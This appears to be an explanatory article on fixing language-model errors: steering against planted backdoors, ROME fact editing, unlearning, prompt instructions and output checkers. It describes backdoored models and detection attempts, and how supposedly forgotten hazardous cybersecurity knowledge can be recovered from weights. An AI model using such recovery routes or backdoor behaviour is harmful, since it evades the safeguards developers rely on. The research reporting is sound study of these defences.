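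Correcting a model by pushing its internal numbers along a direction depends on having the right direction. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used this method to try to switch off backdoors in 16 language models. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They first used a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect models of this kind, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method. They also found that multiple-choice tests could fail to detect the damage these pushes did to a model's written answers.

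### Editing a single fact

Of the ways to correct a network's errors, model editing is meant to be the most like changing a line of code. ROME, a well-known method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes one fact in a language model by changing one table of weights.

The first step is to find where the fact is. The researchers run the model on a sentence like "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then run it again with noise added to the numbers for "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original numbers in one place at a time. If restoring a place brings "Paris" back, the fact seems to pass through there. Restoring blocks of neurons in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had the strongest effect.

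ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ in such a block as a lookup table. A list of numbers $k$, called a key, stands for the subject, and the matrix returns a value $Wk$ that carries information about it. To move the tower to Rome, the researchers search for a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", then change the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T}{k^{*T} C^{-1} k^*}$$

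where $k^*$ is the tower's key and $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by the same vector $v^* - Wk^*$ times

$$s = \frac{k^{*T} C^{-1} k}{k^{*T} C^{-1} k^*}$$

If $s$ is 0, the edit does not affect that subject. If it is 0.3, as it might be for another landmark in Paris, that subject gets 30% of the tower's change. The matrix $C$ reduces overlap along directions that many keys share, but one table serves many subjects, and not every overlap can be zero.

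Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the success of an edit depended heavily on which layer they edited, but the best layer was not the one where tracing had located the fact. The tracing results added almost nothing to predictions of success. Tracing shows where information passes during a normal run, while an edit only has to inject the new answer somewhere before the output, so the best place to edit can easily differ from the place tracing identifies. This complicates the idea that interpretability means finding the broken part so that an engineer can replace it.

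Early tests of editing also overstated how well it worked. The usual test feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it would have produced each next token, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. The test also ends the model's answer at the length of the correct one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) let edited models write their answers freely, as they would in use. The table gives its results for single edits to one language model, on questions from the QAEdit benchmark. A score of 1 means that every edit worked.

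| Editing method | Edited question: usual test | Edited question: realistic test | Reworded question: usual test | Reworded question: realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tunes one layer) | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.966 | 0.560 |
| MEND (trains a second network to make edits) | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.900 | 0.328 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.744 | 0.411 |
| MEMIT (spreads the edit over several layers) | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.791 | 0.450 |

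Plain fine-tuning of one layer did slightly better than ROME here. Each of these edits started from a fresh copy of the model. When the researchers made edits one after another in the same copy, the methods failed badly by the thousandth edit.

Even when an edit changes the intended fact, it may not change other facts that depend on it. A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also conclude that it was in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing a model often failed to change such related facts.

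The neuron studies suggest one reason facts are hard to edit. According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change dozens or hundreds of neurons to remove a fact in their tests. When they interfered with the neurons that a model used to name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The model's remaining information about the book still led it to a writer of that kind.

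### Unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as someone's private details or how to attack computer networks. Programmers need examples of what the model should forget, but they don't need to know where the model stores it. The simplest method reverses gradient descent, so that each step raises the loss on those examples. The loss −ln *p* has no upper limit, and one way to raise it is to ruin the model's general ability to write.

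A low score on the forbidden questions therefore proves little. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes how Zenglin Shi's team at Hefei University of Technology asked a model treated with an existing method which city a certain person lived in. The model repeated one word over and over. It gave the same word when asked about the colour of the person's hair, which was visible in the photograph. This model would have done very well on a test that counts only leaked information.

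Shi's team instead trains a small addition to the model to answer "I don't know" to the private questions, and trains a second addition on knowledge the model should keep. They then discard the parts of the first that conflict most with the second. In tests with 1,000 fictional people, their models mostly refused in fluent sentences and could still interpret medical pictures of the eye. Shi concedes that a model that answers "I don't know" may only have learned to refuse. Leading questions drew less information from his models than from others, but this does not show that the information is gone.

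In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. More than half of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before that training.

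The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some trained the model to scramble its own calculations whenever it read about cybersecurity, much like a backdoor triggered by that topic. These methods looked the most successful on the usual test. Others left the calculations alone until the last few layers, then suppressed the answer that had already formed. With two of the methods, removing a single direction from the model's internal numbers raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from between a third and a half to roughly three-quarters or more. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers.

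Suppression still helps against casual users, but much less against someone who can download the weights and retrain them. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and then asked about others that could not be inferred from them. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its original level. Since the fine-tuning had not taught the models these facts, they must still have been in the weights.

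Tests of whether a model has forgotten something are beginning to improve. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that changed wording and strategic prompts recovered information that standard tests had suggested was gone. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended the standard benchmark with deliberate attempts to extract such information. They also added harmless questions close to the forbidden topic, because a model that has forgotten how to attack a network should still be able to explain what a firewall is.

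Planning the removal before training seems to work better. Anthropic trained a model to store its knowledge of each of four subjects, including virology and nuclear physics, in a separate module. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on it, without harming general performance. Restoring the ability by retraining on a small amount of harmful data, as an attacker might, was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen the subject. But developers have to list the subjects in advance, so the method doesn't cover patterns they don't expect, such as OpenAI's goblins.

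### Instructions and output checks

Correcting an error with an instruction requires the least knowledge, because the writer has to describe the unwanted behaviour but doesn't need to know what caused it or where in the network it is. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces OpenAI's instruction to GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

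The instruction does not change the learned pattern. OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. A more serious habit could also return if a customer replaced the prompt or a long conversation weakened its effect. In some tests, further training seemed to remove emergent misalignment, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original training data. A repair of this kind needs testing with many different prompts and with no prompt.

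The alternative is to let the model answer and then check the result. A program can find the word "goblin" without error, but it can't determine whether the user asked for a fairy tale, and most errors can't be identified by a particular word. Checking is also harder when errors are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a checker catches 99% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In a million answers, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 10,000 good ones, so only about one flagged answer in 100 is harmful. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged answers. A second, slower check may cost little, but human review is expensive.

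Sheng and Lu tried a check of this sort that uses the old model's answer when an update might have broken the new one. They compared several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence and how much less probable the new answer is under the old model. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two models added useful information more often. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely beat the best one alone. Anyone using such a check therefore has to collect examples of what the update broke to choose the sign. They also have to keep the old model running, along with any errors it had.
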